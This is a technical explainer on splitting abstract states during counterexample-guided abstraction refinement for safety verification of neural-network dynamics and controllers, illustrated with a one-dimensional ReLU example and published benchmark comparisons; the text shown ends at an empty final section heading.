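# How to split abstract states of learned dynamics models after a spurious counterexample

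## Why an abstract state has to be split, and what a split should achieve

Model checking searches every state a system could get into, and either finds a route to a bad state or proves that there is none. The method comes from hardware and software verification, where the number of states is finite, though often enormous. A car or a drone has a continuous state (position, speed, heading), so no program can visit all of its infinitely many states. The usual solution is to group the states into finitely many sets and search the sets.

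The grouping is harder to get right when the dynamics are learned, meaning that the function f from the current state to the next contains a trained neural network. The network can be the whole model, as in *A Transition System Abstraction Framework for Neural Network Dynamical System Models* (2024), which aims to use a small graph of transitions in place of a network that models a physical system. It can also be a controller inside the loop. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) uses mountain car, a standard exercise in which a small network picks the throttle for a car that has to get up a hill. The network can also stand in for a camera. In each case, the safety question is whether a system that starts in a given initial set ever enters a given unsafe set when f is applied repeatedly.

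An abstract state, or cell, is a set of concrete states that the analysis treats as one. The analysis draws an edge, called an abstract transition, from one cell to another whenever it cannot rule out that f carries some state in the first cell into the second. Peper and colleagues require the image of each cell under f to lie inside the union of the cells that its edges lead to. If this holds, every concrete trajectory has a matching path of cells, so a graph with no path from the initial cells to the unsafe ones proves the system safe. But the graph can also contain a path to an unsafe cell that no trajectory follows, which is called a spurious counterexample.

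In 2000 Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, made these false paths useful. Their loop, usually shortened to CEGAR, runs as follows.

1. Group the states into cells and compute the edges.
2. Search the graph for a path from an initial cell to an unsafe one. If there is none, the system is safe.
3. Follow the path with concrete states. Start with the initial states in the first cell, apply f, keep only what lands in the next cell, and repeat. If anything survives to the end, the failure is real.
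4. If nothing survives, the path is spurious. Split a cell so that the path disappears, and go back to step 2.

They built the loop for digital circuits. Three refinements were enough to find a previously unknown bug in a Fujitsu multimedia chip that two leading model checkers of the day could not handle. Three years later, *Abstraction and Counterexample-Guided Refinement in Model Checking of Hybrid Systems*, by Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues, extended the loop to systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching. Step 4 still doesn't specify where to split the abstract state.

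### A one-dimensional example

Take a system whose state is a single number x, zero or more, with

f(x) = 2 + 0.5x + 3.5·ReLU(x − 5).

ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0. Neurons that compute it are the most common kind in such networks, and this one has a single ReLU neuron. The neuron is off below 5, where f(x) = 2 + 0.5x, and on above 5, where f(x) = 4x − 15.5. A state that starts at 1 moves to 2.5, 3.25 and 3.625, and gradually approaches 4. A state that starts at 6 moves to 8.5 and then to 18.5.

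Let the initial cell be A = [0,2), the middle cell B = [2,10), and the unsafe cell U = [10,∞). The function is increasing, so we can read each cell's image off its endpoints. A maps to [2,3), which gives the edge A→B. B maps to [3,24.5), which gives edges from B to itself and to U. A model checker would therefore report the path A→B→U.

The counterexample is spurious. Only the states in [6.375,10) step from B into U, since 4x − 15.5 reaches 10 at x = 6.375. The states that arrive in B from A lie in [2,3), and f sends them to [3,3.5).

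The system is safe, and splitting B at a suitable point c proves it with only one extra cell. For any c between 2 and 10, f maps [2,c) to [3,f(c)), so [2,c) is an invariant, a set that the dynamics never leaves, exactly when f(c) ≤ c. This holds exactly when 4 ≤ c ≤ 31/6 (about 5.17), because the graph of f meets the diagonal at those two endpoints and lies below it only between them. If B is split at any such c, the edges from A lead into [2,c) and no edge leaves it, so no path from A reaches U.

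### Reached, failure-leading and irrelevant states

Step 3 of the loop also identifies the failing cell, which is the last cell a concrete trajectory can reach by following the path. In the example, this cell is B. The states in the failing cell fall into groups according to what happens before and after them.

| Part of B | Where f sends it | Group |
|---|---|---|
| [2,3) | [3,3.5) | reached |
| [3,6.375) | [3.5,10) | irrelevant |
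| [6.375,10) | [10,24.5) | failure-leading |

Reached states are those where trajectories following the path arrive. Failure-leading states have a concrete step to the next cell of the path. Irrelevant states are neither. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues give the example of a cell with three states, 7, 8 and 9. Trajectories arrive at 9 and stop there, the step towards failure starts from 7, and 8 is irrelevant. Tian and Duan (2010) call these groups dead, bad and isolated in *Making Abstraction Refinement Efficient in Model Checking*, and variants of these names are common in the literature.

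No trajectory leads from a reached state in the cell to the failure. The graph still contains such a path because the same cell also holds states that do lead to the failure, and a graph search doesn't track which state in the cell it arrived at. Splitting the cell to separate these two groups of states removes the path, as long as the edges are accurate.

Irrelevant states have no part in the false path, so a cut may leave them on either side. The name is slightly misleading, though, because the cut often has to pass through them. In the example, the entire window from 4 to 31/6 lies among them.

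### Merged states and loose transitions

The false paths discussed so far arise because cell B holds states that behave differently and the graph treats them alike. A false path can also come from an edge that should not exist. To draw edges, the analysis needs a bound on where f sends the states in a cell, and for a neural network that bound nearly always includes states that f does not reach from that cell. If the excess extends into another cell, the analysis has to draw an edge to that cell. An edge that corresponds to no concrete step is called a loose transition.

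The running example has exact bounds, so all its edges are real. The bounds can become loose if the same function is written differently. Since ReLU(x − 5) equals x − 5 + ReLU(5 − x), f(x) can also be written as 4x − 15.5 + 3.5·ReLU(5 − x). The cell [2,4) is invariant because f maps it to [3,4). Interval arithmetic, which takes about the least compute of any method for bounding a network, bounds each term separately and adds the results. On [2,4), the term 4x − 15.5 runs from −7.5 to 0.5, and the ReLU term falls from 10.5 to 3.5. The summed bounds run from −4 to 11, which crosses 10, so the graph gets an edge from [2,4) to U even though no state in the cell reaches U. The bounds are loose because interval arithmetic doesn't account for one term falling as the other rises.

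In this case the set of failure-leading states is empty, so a rule that cuts between those states and the reached states has nothing to separate. The natural fix is a tighter bound, which removes the edge without adding cells. Splitting the cell can also help, because the surplus usually shrinks with the cell. Over [3,4), for example, the same arithmetic gives a range from 0 to 7.5, well short of U. Such a split works by narrowing the bound, so it should be made where the bound improves most.

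When a spurious counterexample comes from merged states, tighter bounds cannot remove it. In the original example, A→B→U remains however tight the bound is, because x = 7 lies in B and f(7) = 12.5. The point x = 7 is a witness, a concrete state that shows the transition is possible. Finding a witness proves that the edge is real and the cell has to be split, whereas a proof that no witness exists means the edge can be removed.

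The loop of 2000 did not need this distinction because it assumed that every abstract transition has at least one concrete step behind it. Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues dropped that assumption and use a separate operation for each cause. They split a cell when trajectories following the path reach only part of it, and they delete an edge when no trajectory crosses it. They also try a bound that is quick to compute first, and use a slower one only where the first fails. For ordinary programs, *Partial Predicate Abstraction and Counter-Example Guided Refinement* (2017) similarly switches between refining the abstraction and refining the approximation, depending on where the imprecision came from.

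How much of the problem comes from loose bounds depends on the system and the type of bound. In the mountain car experiments of Peper and colleagues, which used 10,000 cells, box-shaped bounds gave a maximum of 80 successors per cell. Polytopes, which can follow slanted edges, reduced the maximum to 51 and raised the share of truly safe cells that the checker could verify from 0.836 to 0.891. Sampling gave a maximum of 10, but it can miss real transitions, so its results are not proof.

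Wide bounds also cause a problem in step 3. If the analysis overestimates the set of reached states, it may fail to show that a path is spurious. Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues argue that when this happens even with tight bounds, the margin between safe and unsafe is probably thin, and redesigning the system may be wiser than refining further. That is sensible advice for the low-dimensional systems they had in mind, but it is much less persuasive for a large network, where the bound may be poor even when the margin is large.

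The name CEGAR also covers refining a simplified network rather than an abstract state space. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) merges neurons that influence the output in the same direction, choosing the weights so that the smaller network's output is never below the original's. If the smaller network's output stays under a threshold, so does the original's. When the verifier returns an input that violates the property only on the smaller network, the method splits a merged neuron back into two. This process always ends if the underlying verifier does, because enough splits restore the original network. Preparing a network for merging can quadruple its neurons, and the savings were modest. On collision-avoidance networks, in the completed runs that used the most aggressive merging, the final network averaged 268.8 nodes,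 compared with 310 in the original. A later comparison on the same family of networks, in *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022), found no progress in size reduction and attributed much of this to the quadrupling. Splitting merged neurons might tighten a loose transition, but it cannot separate two states that share a cell.

### How to judge a splitting rule

Many cuts can remove the same false path, and the most basic test for comparing them is progress. A splitting rule has one-step progress if a single refinement is guaranteed to remove the spurious counterexample that triggered it, and eventual progress if finitely many refinements are guaranteed to. In the example, a cut of B at c removes A→B→U exactly when c lies between 3 and 6.375. Otherwise one piece, the upper if c is too low and the lower if c is too high, still contains both states reached from A and states that step into U. Only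 cuts between 4 and 31/6, about a third of that range, also finish the proof.

Splitting rules also differ in how many cells they add. Cutting one cell in two adds one cell. But if a rule states its cut as a predicate, a yes-or-no condition such as "x is below 5", and applies it everywhere, it splits every cell that the boundary crosses. Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues refine only locally, and they note this as a difference from a rival method that refines globally. New cells also need new incoming and outgoing edges, and with learned dynamics, computing each new set of edges requires bounding the network again. Finding the split that adds the fewest cells is NP-hard in general, so practical rules produce a reasonably good split instead.

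The last test of a split is how much computation it requires. Finding the cut may mean propagating sets of states forwards through a network or, harder still, backwards. The analysis must then compute with the shapes the cut leaves. This adds no difficulty in the running example, because cutting an interval gives two intervals. In two dimensions, however, the reached states might fill one corner of a rectangular cell and leave an L-shaped remainder. An analysis that handles only boxes must then add extra cells or move the cut. One that handles polyhedra can follow slanted boundaries, but it needs more computation. Peper and colleagues measured the difference on a simulated unicycle with 216,000 cells, using polytopes for the images of cells. Polytopes raised the time to build the abstraction from 9 seconds to 162 but the share of safe cells verified only from 0.217 to 0.220, so more precise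 shapes are clearly not worth using everywhere.

### Why the loop may never end

The refinement loop must stop on a finite system because each split leaves at least one concrete state in every cell, so the possible splits eventually run out, as Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues observe. A continuous cell can always be split again, so Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues do not guarantee termination. They also point out that a finite abstraction good enough to settle the question may not exist.

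Even where one does exist, the loop can miss it. For example, cutting B at 5.5, which is between 3 and 6.375, removes A→B→U. But f maps [2,5.5) to [3,6.5), which overlaps the upper piece, so the checker now finds A→[2,5.5)→[5.5,10)→U, which is also spurious. Cutting [2,5.5) at 5.2 removes that path, but A→[2,5.2)→[5.2,5.5)→[5.5,10)→U replaces it. If the cuts keep moving down towards 31/6 without reaching it, each one removes the current false path and leaves another that is one cell longer. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) describes the same problem for programs, where refinement eliminates the abstract error paths of the given length but paths of other lengths may remain. One-step and eventual progress are guarantees about one false path at a time, so they don't ensure that the loop will deal with all of them and end.

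Tian and Duan use broader definitions, which show what a cut would have to take into account. They call a state dead if a trajectory can reach it after entering the cell and staying there for any number of steps, and bad if a trajectory from it can move to the next cell after staying for any number of steps. In B, this makes [2,4) dead and everything above 31/6 bad. The states from 4 to 31/6 are isolated, and this interval is exactly the window for an invariant. Building these sets step by step takes infinitely many steps in the example, but the process must stop in the finite models that Tian and Duan work with.

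Refinement sometimes succeeds with a less precise successor function where the exact one fails. Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues give the example of a puzzle about whether a set of rules for rewriting strings of the letters M, I and U can turn MI into MU. Refinement with the exact set of successors never terminates. A cruder successor function works because it ignores the detail that keeps changing and tracks only the number of I's modulo 3. It splits one cell in two, and this single split proves that MU is unreachable.

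In practice people limit the number of refinements, and the results vary a good deal. Peper and colleagues refined mountain car from 400 cells to about 6,500, and with box bounds the share of safe cells verified rose from 0.081 to 0.430. Their unicycle, which has a conventional controller, went from 8,000 cells to about 15,000, and the share fell from 0.094 to 0.045. They attribute this to cells with an edge back to themselves. Both tasks require the system to reach a goal, so a path that stays in one cell forever counts as a counterexample. This problem does not arise when checking only safety.

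*S^3* (Peper, Gast and colleagues, 2026) compares refinement with a grid of roughly the same size whose lines were tuned by gradient descent. On mountain car, with about 10,000 cells, refinement verified 43.6% of the truly safe volume and the tuned grid verified 30.0%. On the unicycle, with about a million cells, refinement verified 45.2% in 4,262 seconds, while the tuned grid verified 78.6% in 1,098 seconds.

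## Cutting a cell in half, and choosing the dimension to cut

The simplest way to split a cell is to cut it at its midpoint. This doesn't require working out which states are reached and which lead to failure, and both halves of a box are boxes, so later steps need no new shapes. But the midpoint is chosen without regard to the false path, so it can take many such cuts to achieve what one well-placed cut would.

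In the running example, the failing cell is B = [2,10), so the first cut is at 6. The lower half, [2,6), maps to [3,8.5), and the upper half, [6,10), maps to [8.5,24.5). The only edge from A now leads to [2,6), which has no edge to U, so the cut removes the path A→B→U. But [2,6) has an edge to [6,10), and the checker reports a longer path, A→[2,6)→[6,10)→U.

This path is also spurious, because trajectories from A arrive in [2,3), while only states from 5.375 upwards step from [2,6) into [6,10). The failing cell is now [2,6), so the next cut is at its midpoint, 4. The piece [2,4) is an invariant, which completes the proof after two splits. B now contains three cells, whereas a single cut in the window from 4 to 31/6 would have left two.

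The second cut was lucky, because 4 is at the edge of that window. If the cut had been at 3.9, f would map [2,3.9) to [3,3.95), which overlaps the next cell. A loop that halves only the failing cell would cut at 2.95, 3.425 and 3.6625, all below the window, and leave [3.9,6) uncut. Halving every cell on the path would cut [3.9,6) at 4.95 and finish the proof in one round.

### Choosing the dimension

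In one dimension, the only choice is which cell to halve. In n dimensions, we must also choose which sides to cut. Halving every side at once avoids this choice but turns one cell into 2^n cells, which is 16 for a system with four state variables. Halving only the widest side produces two cells, and the analysis can then check whether another cut is needed. If the dimensions have different units, such as metres and radians, their widths must first be put on a common scale, for example by dividing each by the width of the original box in that dimension.

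But the widest dimension may have little effect on the output. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) introduced the verification tool ReluVal, which instead halves the input with the largest smear. An input's smear is the steepest slope any output can have in that input anywhere in the box, multiplied by the width of the box in that input. ReluVal bounds the slopes by passing intervals backwards through the network.

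The paper's small example network shows how the choice of dimension affects the result. It has two inputs, x between 4 and 6 and y between 1 and 5. Its hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and its output is their difference, x + 2y. The goal is to prove that the output never exceeds 20. Interval arithmetic subtracts the range [5,11] from [11,27] and gets [0,22], whose upper bound is too high. The slopes are 1 and 2 and the widths are 2 and 4, so the smears are 2 for x and 8 for y. Cutting y at 3 gives the ranges [2,16] and [6,20], which prove the property. Cutting x at 5 instead would leave an upper bound of 21.

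Using smear to choose which input to bisect, instead of taking the inputs in turn, reduced the average depth of ReluVal's bisection tree by 10.85% on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs. It also reduced running time by up to 96.04%. A small reduction in depth can save this much time because each extra level can double the number of boxes.

The smear was already used in interval methods for global optimization, which find a function's minimum by discarding boxes that cannot contain it. Csendes (2007), in *Interval Analysis*, reports that such rules clearly beat the widest-dimension rule in numerical tests, especially on hard problems. Csendes also describes a study of which cuts were best in hindsight, which found that they raised the lower bound of the worse half rather than making the bounds as narrow as possible. Something similar should hold for safety, where a bound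 only has to stay clear of the unsafe set, whatever its total width.

None of these rules determines which cell to cut next. *Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Efficient Partitioning with Applications in Control Systems* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2020) uses simulation to choose. The method runs the network on random inputs and draws a box around the outputs. A cell whose computed bound lies inside that box needs no further cuts, because it cannot enlarge the final result. An earlier simulation-guided method halved the newest remaining cell first. The paper's greedy version halves the cell whose bound extends furthest outside the box.

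On a random network with two inputs and 50 hidden neurons, two seconds of cutting in the greedy order gave an output region 1.8% larger than the true one. This error was at least 79% smaller than the stack order's error with the same type of bound. But on another small network, with a fixed number of bound computations, the stack order gave tighter boxes when Everett and colleagues used the more precise bounds, while the greedy order gave tighter convex hulls. On a deeper network, the greedy order gave both tighter boxes and tighter convex hulls.

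Over many time steps, the timing of a split matters too. In *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023) estimate how fast the computed intervals contract and use that estimate to decide when and where to split.

### When repeated halving must remove a false path

Suppose that no cell along a false path has a side longer than w. The distance between two states is their largest difference in any coordinate. Let L be the largest factor by which f can stretch a distance. Suppose also that the computed bound on a cell's image overshoots the true image by at most K·w, for some constant K.

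An edge from cell P to cell Q then means that f maps some state in P to within K·w of a state in Q. Every other state in Q is at most w further away. So if the graph contains a path of cells P₀→P₁→…→Pₘ, we can pick one state pᵢ from each cell such that f(pᵢ) lies within (K+1)w of the next state, pᵢ₊₁. These states form an approximate trajectory with a small jump at each step.

Now compare it with the true trajectory that starts at p₀. At each step, f stretches the existing error by at most L, and the new jump adds at most (K+1)w. After m steps the two differ by at most

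E = (K+1) · w · (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵐ⁻¹).

If the reached states of the failing cell lie at a distance δ from the failure-leading states, the false path can remain only while E is large enough to cover that distance. E shrinks in proportion to w, so repeated halving eventually removes the path. Strictly, δ is the distance that remains after thickening the path's cells slightly, because the approximate trajectory may pass just outside them.

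The argument holds only if the bounds tighten as the cells shrink. The ReluVal paper proves that they do for interval arithmetic on ReLU networks. Cutting each input range into N equal pieces leaves the output bound too wide by at most a constant divided by N. The running example shows this when f is written in the awkward form 4x − 15.5 + 3.5·ReLU(5 − x). On a cell of width w that lies below x = 5, interval arithmetic overshoots by exactly 3.5w at each end, so halving the cell halves the overshoot.

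It also needs a positive gap. With exact bounds, the reached states [2,3) and the failure-leading states [6.375,10) of B are 3.375 apart, so no piece narrower than that can contain states from both. Two rounds of halving give pieces of width 2 and are certain to remove A→B→U. The first cut left pieces of width 4, which is too wide for that guarantee, and removed the path only because the cut point, 6, lies between the two sets.

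Finally, the splitting rule must keep cutting every relevant dimension and every cell along the path. Csendes and Ratz (1997), in *Subdivision Direction Selection in Interval Methods for Global Optimization*, call a rule balanced if it cuts every dimension infinitely often in any endless sequence of nested boxes. They prove that the widths of the boxes their algorithm examines go to zero if and only if the rule is balanced. The widest-dimension rule is balanced, since a dimension left uncut eventually becomes the widest. The smear rule may stop cutting a dimension when the slope in it tends to zero. This is harmless in optimization, because the boxes then close in on a region where every point is a minimum, but it can harm a safety proof if the slope is zero for one output while the dimension affects the system in another way.

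To finish a proof, halving has to remove false paths of every length, and the sum in E grows quickly with path length. With L = 4, the slope of f above 5, the sum is 341 after five steps.

The whole proof can be guaranteed to succeed if the system has an invariant with some margin. Suppose a set I contains all the initial states and no unsafe ones, and every state within a distance μ of f(I) is also in I. Take all the cells that overlap I. Their computed images lie within (L+K)w of f(I), so once (L+K)w is below μ, their edges lead only to cells that overlap I. If no cell mixes safe and unsafe states, none of these cells is unsafe and the proof is complete. Ratschan's *Safety verification of non-linear hybrid systems is quasi-decidable* proves a related result for a very general class of hybrid systems. Its algorithm terminates whenever the property would still hold after a small perturbation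 of the system, which Ratschan argues is usual for well-designed systems.

In the running example, [0,5) is such an invariant, because f maps it to [2,4.5), which leaves a margin of 0.5. With the awkward form of f, the overshoot of 3.5w for the cell just below 5 must fit within that margin, so w can be at most 1/7. Repeated halving of B first gets below this limit at a width of 1/8. If every piece is halved equally, that makes 64 cells, compared with three under exact bounds, and A has to be cut into four as well. Lower cells can be wider, since a cell that ends at b can have a width of up to (6 − b)/7.

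### When there is no gap, and how the cell count grows

Suppose the reached and failure-leading states touch at a point a third of the way across the failing cell. Repeated halving puts cuts at halves, quarters and eighths, but never at a third, so one piece always contains both kinds of state and the false path remains. In two dimensions, the sets can touch along a slanted line, and no finite number of boxes can separate them. The number of boxes that straddle the line roughly doubles each time their widths halve.

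Without a margin, the loop can also keep running even when each path has a gap. If the initial set in the example were [0,31/6) instead of [0,2), the system would still be safe. But 31/6 lies 19/48 of the way across B, so repeated halving never puts a boundary there. The cell containing 31/6 therefore always includes both initial states and states that f moves upwards until they reach U. The gap shrinks along with the cells, so halving only replaces each false path with a longer one.

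Cutting without a margin is a bigger problem when the bounds are loose. Earlier, the cut at 4 finished the proof because the bounds were exact. With the awkward form of f, a cell of width w that ends at 4 has a computed image that reaches up to 4 + 3.5w, so the cell has an edge across the cut however small w is.

Even with a comfortable margin, the number of cells can be unmanageable. If the proof needs cells 1/64 as wide as the original, uniform halving produces 64 of them in one dimension, 4,096 in two and about 16.8 million in four, so a practical rule has to avoid most of these cuts. The convergence formula in the ReluVal paper doesn't show this growth, because it takes a union over only N boxes, whereas covering an input with d dimensions takes N^d. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018), a follow-up, acknowledges that input bisection becomes drastically less efficient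 as the number of inputs rises.

### Trainify: cutting only the dimensions in the property

One way to make fewer cuts is to cut only the dimensions that appear in the safety property. *Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) does this for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. The controller receives the lower and upper bounds of the current cell instead of the exact state, so it takes the same action everywhere in the cell. To find a cell's successors, the analysis only has to bound the known physics under that action, so the network can be any size.

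A standard model checker then searches the resulting graph. If a property fails, Trainify splits the abstract states where it fails, retrains the controller on the finer cells and checks again. Jin and colleagues rejected cutting a cell along all n dimensions because that would produce 2^n new cells. In their mountain car example, the property is that the car eventually reaches the hilltop. This involves only the car's position, so only the position range is split. A cell with positions from 0 to 0.2 and velocities from 0 to 0.02 becomes two cells, divided at position 0.1.

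This rule is not balanced. In their example, the next position is the current position plus the velocity, so the original cell's next positions range from 0 to 0.22. Cutting position into thinner slices narrows this range, but never below the 0.02 that comes from the velocity. A false path that depends on that 0.02 spread will remain however many times position is cut.

Retraining may still remove the counterexample, because the controller, and therefore f, changes after each split. This makes progress hard to define, since a path can disappear because the system changed, even if the cut didn't separate the path's states. Trainify also doesn't check whether a counterexample is spurious before splitting. Jin and colleagues accept the extra rounds of training and report that the finer cells improve the controller's performance.

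Trainify verified all 16 combinations of property and network across six small control tasks. For conventionally trained controllers, the verifier Verisig 2.0 succeeded on eight of the 16. It did not support six of the others, and simulations showed real violations in the remaining two. The comparison supports training and verifying together, but it does not isolate the effect of the splitting rule.

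### A comparison with a camera in the loop

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) test splitting rules more directly in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*. Their controllers choose actions from camera images. Because no formula gives the image for a state, they replaced the camera with a second network, which they trained to generate a 96×96 image from the state. The verifier can then follow a box of initial states through the image network, the controller and the physics for 20 steps.

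Each cell gets one of three verdicts: every state in it satisfies the property, every state violates it, or the result is unknown. Cells with either of the first two verdicts count as certified, and unknown cells are candidates for splitting. The cells partition the set of initial states and have no transition edges between them, and the method does not search for a path to failure. The experiment therefore measures how well a rule sorts and tightens cells over many steps, not whether it removes a spurious path.

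The four benchmarks are CartPole (keep a pole within 12 degrees of upright), MountainCar (reach the hilltop), Pendulum (bring the angle down to 0.15) and a braking car that must stop close behind another vehicle without hitting it. The initial sets of MountainCar and Pendulum are two-dimensional, and those of the other two are four-dimensional. Every rule got 400 seconds of CPU time on the two-dimensional benchmarks and 800 seconds on the four-dimensional ones, including any simulations it used.

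Geng and colleagues distinguish two reasons for an unknown verdict, similar to the two causes of spurious paths. A mixed cell contains both satisfying and violating states, so no bound can certify the whole cell. A loose cell contains only satisfying or only violating states, but its bounds are too wide to show this. To tell them apart, the method simulates 1,000 trajectories and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the margin by which each initial state satisfies or violates the property.

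If the predicted margin changes sign within a cell, the method treats the cell as mixed and splits it along the dimension in which the margin varies most. It also uses the predictions to choose which cells to try first and which to split without running the verifier. Prediction errors cannot make a certificate wrong, because every result comes from the verifier's bounds.

For a loose cell, the method uses an action-divergence score. For each dimension d, it imagines cutting the cell in half and simulates one trajectory from the centre of each half. The score is

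S_d = Σₜ |uₜ⁽¹⁾ − uₜ⁽²⁾|,

where uₜ⁽¹⁾ and uₜ⁽²⁾ are the controller's actions at step t on the two trajectories, and the sum runs over all 20 steps. The method cuts the dimension with the highest score. If the two halves lead to very different actions, cutting there should remove much of the uncertainty about what the controller will do.

The table gives the percentage of the initial set that was still unknown when time ran out. The rules in all but the first row and the greedy simulation-guided row used the Gaussian process to order the cells, so they differ only in how they split.

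| Splitting rule | MountainCar (2-D) | Pendulum (2-D) | CartPole (4-D) | Braking (4-D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All dimensions, largest cell first | 0.94 | 22.68 | 27.46 | 87.21 |
| All dimensions | 1.01 | 20.44 | 21.88 | 80.55 |
| Widest dimension | 1.01 | 12.64 | 17.94 | 76.39 |
| Property-driven (mixed-cell rule everywhere) | 1.01 | 4.29 | 63.36 | 60.96 |
| Largest smear | 1.01 | 7.85 | 86.11 | 83.25 |
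| Greedy simulation-guided | 0.94 | 37.37 | 33.29 | 96.28 |
| Action-guided | 1.01 | 4.31 | 8.18 | 55.55 |

On CartPole, the action-guided rule left less than half as much unknown as the next-best rule. It was also the only rule to certify 90% of the set within the time limit, taking 556 seconds. On Pendulum, it practically tied with the property-driven rule. On MountainCar, every rule ended with about 1% unknown, but the smear rule took 211 seconds to certify 90% of the set, compared with 68 for the action-guided rule and 63 for cutting all dimensions.

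The smear rule did badly on the four-dimensional tasks because Geng and colleagues applied it to the controller's current action. In CartPole the image shows the cart's position and the pole's angle, but not their speeds. The current action therefore has zero slope in the cart's velocity, and the rule never cuts that dimension. But the velocity determines where the cart will be in later images, so a wide range of velocities soon produces a wide range of images and actions. The braking task has the same problem with the brake gain and the base deceleration.

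The property-driven rule failed on CartPole for a related reason. The cart's velocity hardly affects whether the pole stays up, so the rule made only 6% of its cuts in that dimension, compared with 34% for the action-guided rule. But velocity greatly affects how tightly the verifier can bound the answer.

This result is evidence against the one-step smear more than against slopes in general. A slope computed through all 20 steps would include the effect of velocity. In a transition graph, even one step may be enough, because the edges depend on the whole next state and the cart's next position depends directly on its velocity. A smear computed for the full function f would therefore be nonzero in the velocity dimension.

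The quality of the bounds mattered at least as much as the cuts. When Geng and colleagues used plain interval arithmetic and cut every dimension, the verifier checked 132,689 CartPole cells and certified none of the set. With tighter linear bounds and the same splitting method, it checked about 14,500 cells and certified over 70% of it. The image network and the controller caused 67% to 78% of the excess width on average, and a larger share for larger boxes.

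The action-guided rule also needs simulations, which took 70 of the 800 seconds on CartPole. All the certificates apply to the loop with the generated images. The researchers tested how closely these images match the real camera's, but did not prove a bound on the difference.

### Cutting where the measured error is largest

When the true dynamics are known, we can bound how far a learned model is from them. In *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) refine cells to prove that a neural model f stays within a distance ε of the true dynamics g.

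1. Replace g by its linear approximation at the centre of the cell, plus a box that contains the approximation error.
2. If that box is wider than ε, split the cell immediately, without analysing the network.
3. Otherwise, have a network verifier search for a state where f might differ from g by more than ε. If there is none, the cell is certified.
4. If the verifier finds a state, compute the actual difference there. A difference above ε is a real counterexample. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious, and the method splits the cell.

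To choose the dimension, the method moves a short distance from the centre along each dimension in which g is nonlinear and measures the linear approximation's error there. It then halves the cell, giving priority to the dimensions with the largest errors. Eventually it also cuts every dimension that affects the network's output nonlinearly. The method handles each output separately, so an output that is linear in the true system may need no cuts for the approximation.

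Mathiesen and colleagues certified a spacecraft model with seven input dimensions in 94.51 seconds, while the previous method timed out after an hour. Where errors are hard to bound, the number of cells can still be very large. In another test, they compared a network of 66,947 parameters with one of about 4.2 million that had learned the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic system with three variables. The comparison required 3,504,327 cells and more than 89 hours.

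The result affects how a transition graph can be refined, although these cells are not nodes of one either. For a graph built from f to cover the true system, each computed image has to be widened by ε. The jump at each step of the approximate trajectory then becomes (K+1)w + ε, and halving the cells does not reduce ε. However small the cells, refinement is then sure to remove a false path only if its gap is larger than ε(1 + L + … + Lᵐ⁻¹). Mathiesen and colleagues note that ε can vary from cell to cell, so one could certify a smaller error in the cells along a false path.

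## Cutting where a neuron switches on or off

Bisection cuts cells in half regardless of where f's behaviour changes. If f contains a ReLU network, the network's formula changes only where some neuron switches on or off. In the running example this happens at x = 5, where the slope jumps from 0.5 to 4. Away from these places the network is affine (it multiplies its input by a fixed matrix and adds a constant), so it is easy to bound exactly. This suggests cutting cells where neurons switch.

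### How neurons divide the state space

An activation pattern records which neurons are on or off for a given input. For a fixed pattern, each ReLU either passes its input unchanged or outputs zero, so the network reduces to one affine function.

A first-layer neuron with weights w and bias b receives w·x + b, so it switches where

w·x + b = 0.

This boundary is a point in one dimension, a line in two and a hyperplane in general. A neuron in a deeper layer receives the outputs of the layer before it. As long as the earlier neurons keep their pattern, these outputs equal Mx + m for some matrix M and vector m, so the deeper neuron switches where

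w·(Mx + m) + b = 0.

We can compute M and m layer by layer, starting from the identity matrix and the zero vector. For a layer with weight matrix W and bias vector c, we replace M by WM and m by Wm + c, then zero the rows of both for the neurons that are off.

Since M and m depend on the earlier pattern, a deeper neuron's boundary can bend where an earlier neuron switches. Suppose a first-layer neuron outputs ReLU(x) and a deeper neuron receives ReLU(x) + y − 1, with y never negative. The deeper neuron switches along y = 1 where x is negative and along y = 1 − x where x is positive.

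Each neuron contributes one linear inequality, so the states that share an on/off pattern form a polyhedron, and the network is affine on each polyhedron. If the network is only a controller, f is affine there only if the physics is too. Vincent and Schwager (2022) faced this problem in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* with an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a runway. They trained another network to approximate the physics, so that the camera model, the controller and the aircraft's motion formed one large ReLU network.

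### How many patterns there are

A network with N neurons has at most 2^N on/off patterns, but usually no input can produce most of them. Vincent and Schwager report that N^n is a better estimate in practice, where n is the number of inputs. Their learned model of the van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-dimensional test system, has 40 neurons. The bound is 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, and the estimate is 40², or 1,600, but the network has only 248 affine pieces. The number can grow much faster with depth. *REALM* (Cheng, Na and Li, 2026) cites an upper bound proportional to w^(nL), where w is the width of the widest layer and L is the number of layers.

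The number of possible patterns also grows with the number of steps. Applying f for T steps is the same as running a network made of T copies of f, which has TN neurons and up to 2^(TN) patterns. In the running example, the neuron's second copy switches where f(x) = 5. Below 5, this means 2 + 0.5x = 5, but the solution x = 6 is outside that range, so there is no boundary there. Above 5, it means 4x − 15.5 = 5, which gives a boundary at x = 5.125. Two steps therefore divide the states into three intervals, [0,5), [5,5.125) and [5.125,∞). The fourth pattern, off and then on, is impossible because f maps [0,5) to [2,4.5), where the neuron is still off.

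A third step adds a boundary at 5.15625, and in general T steps give only T + 1 intervals. In two dimensions the number of pieces can grow much faster. The van der Pol model has 248 pieces for one step and 33,946 for ten.

### What the cut repairs

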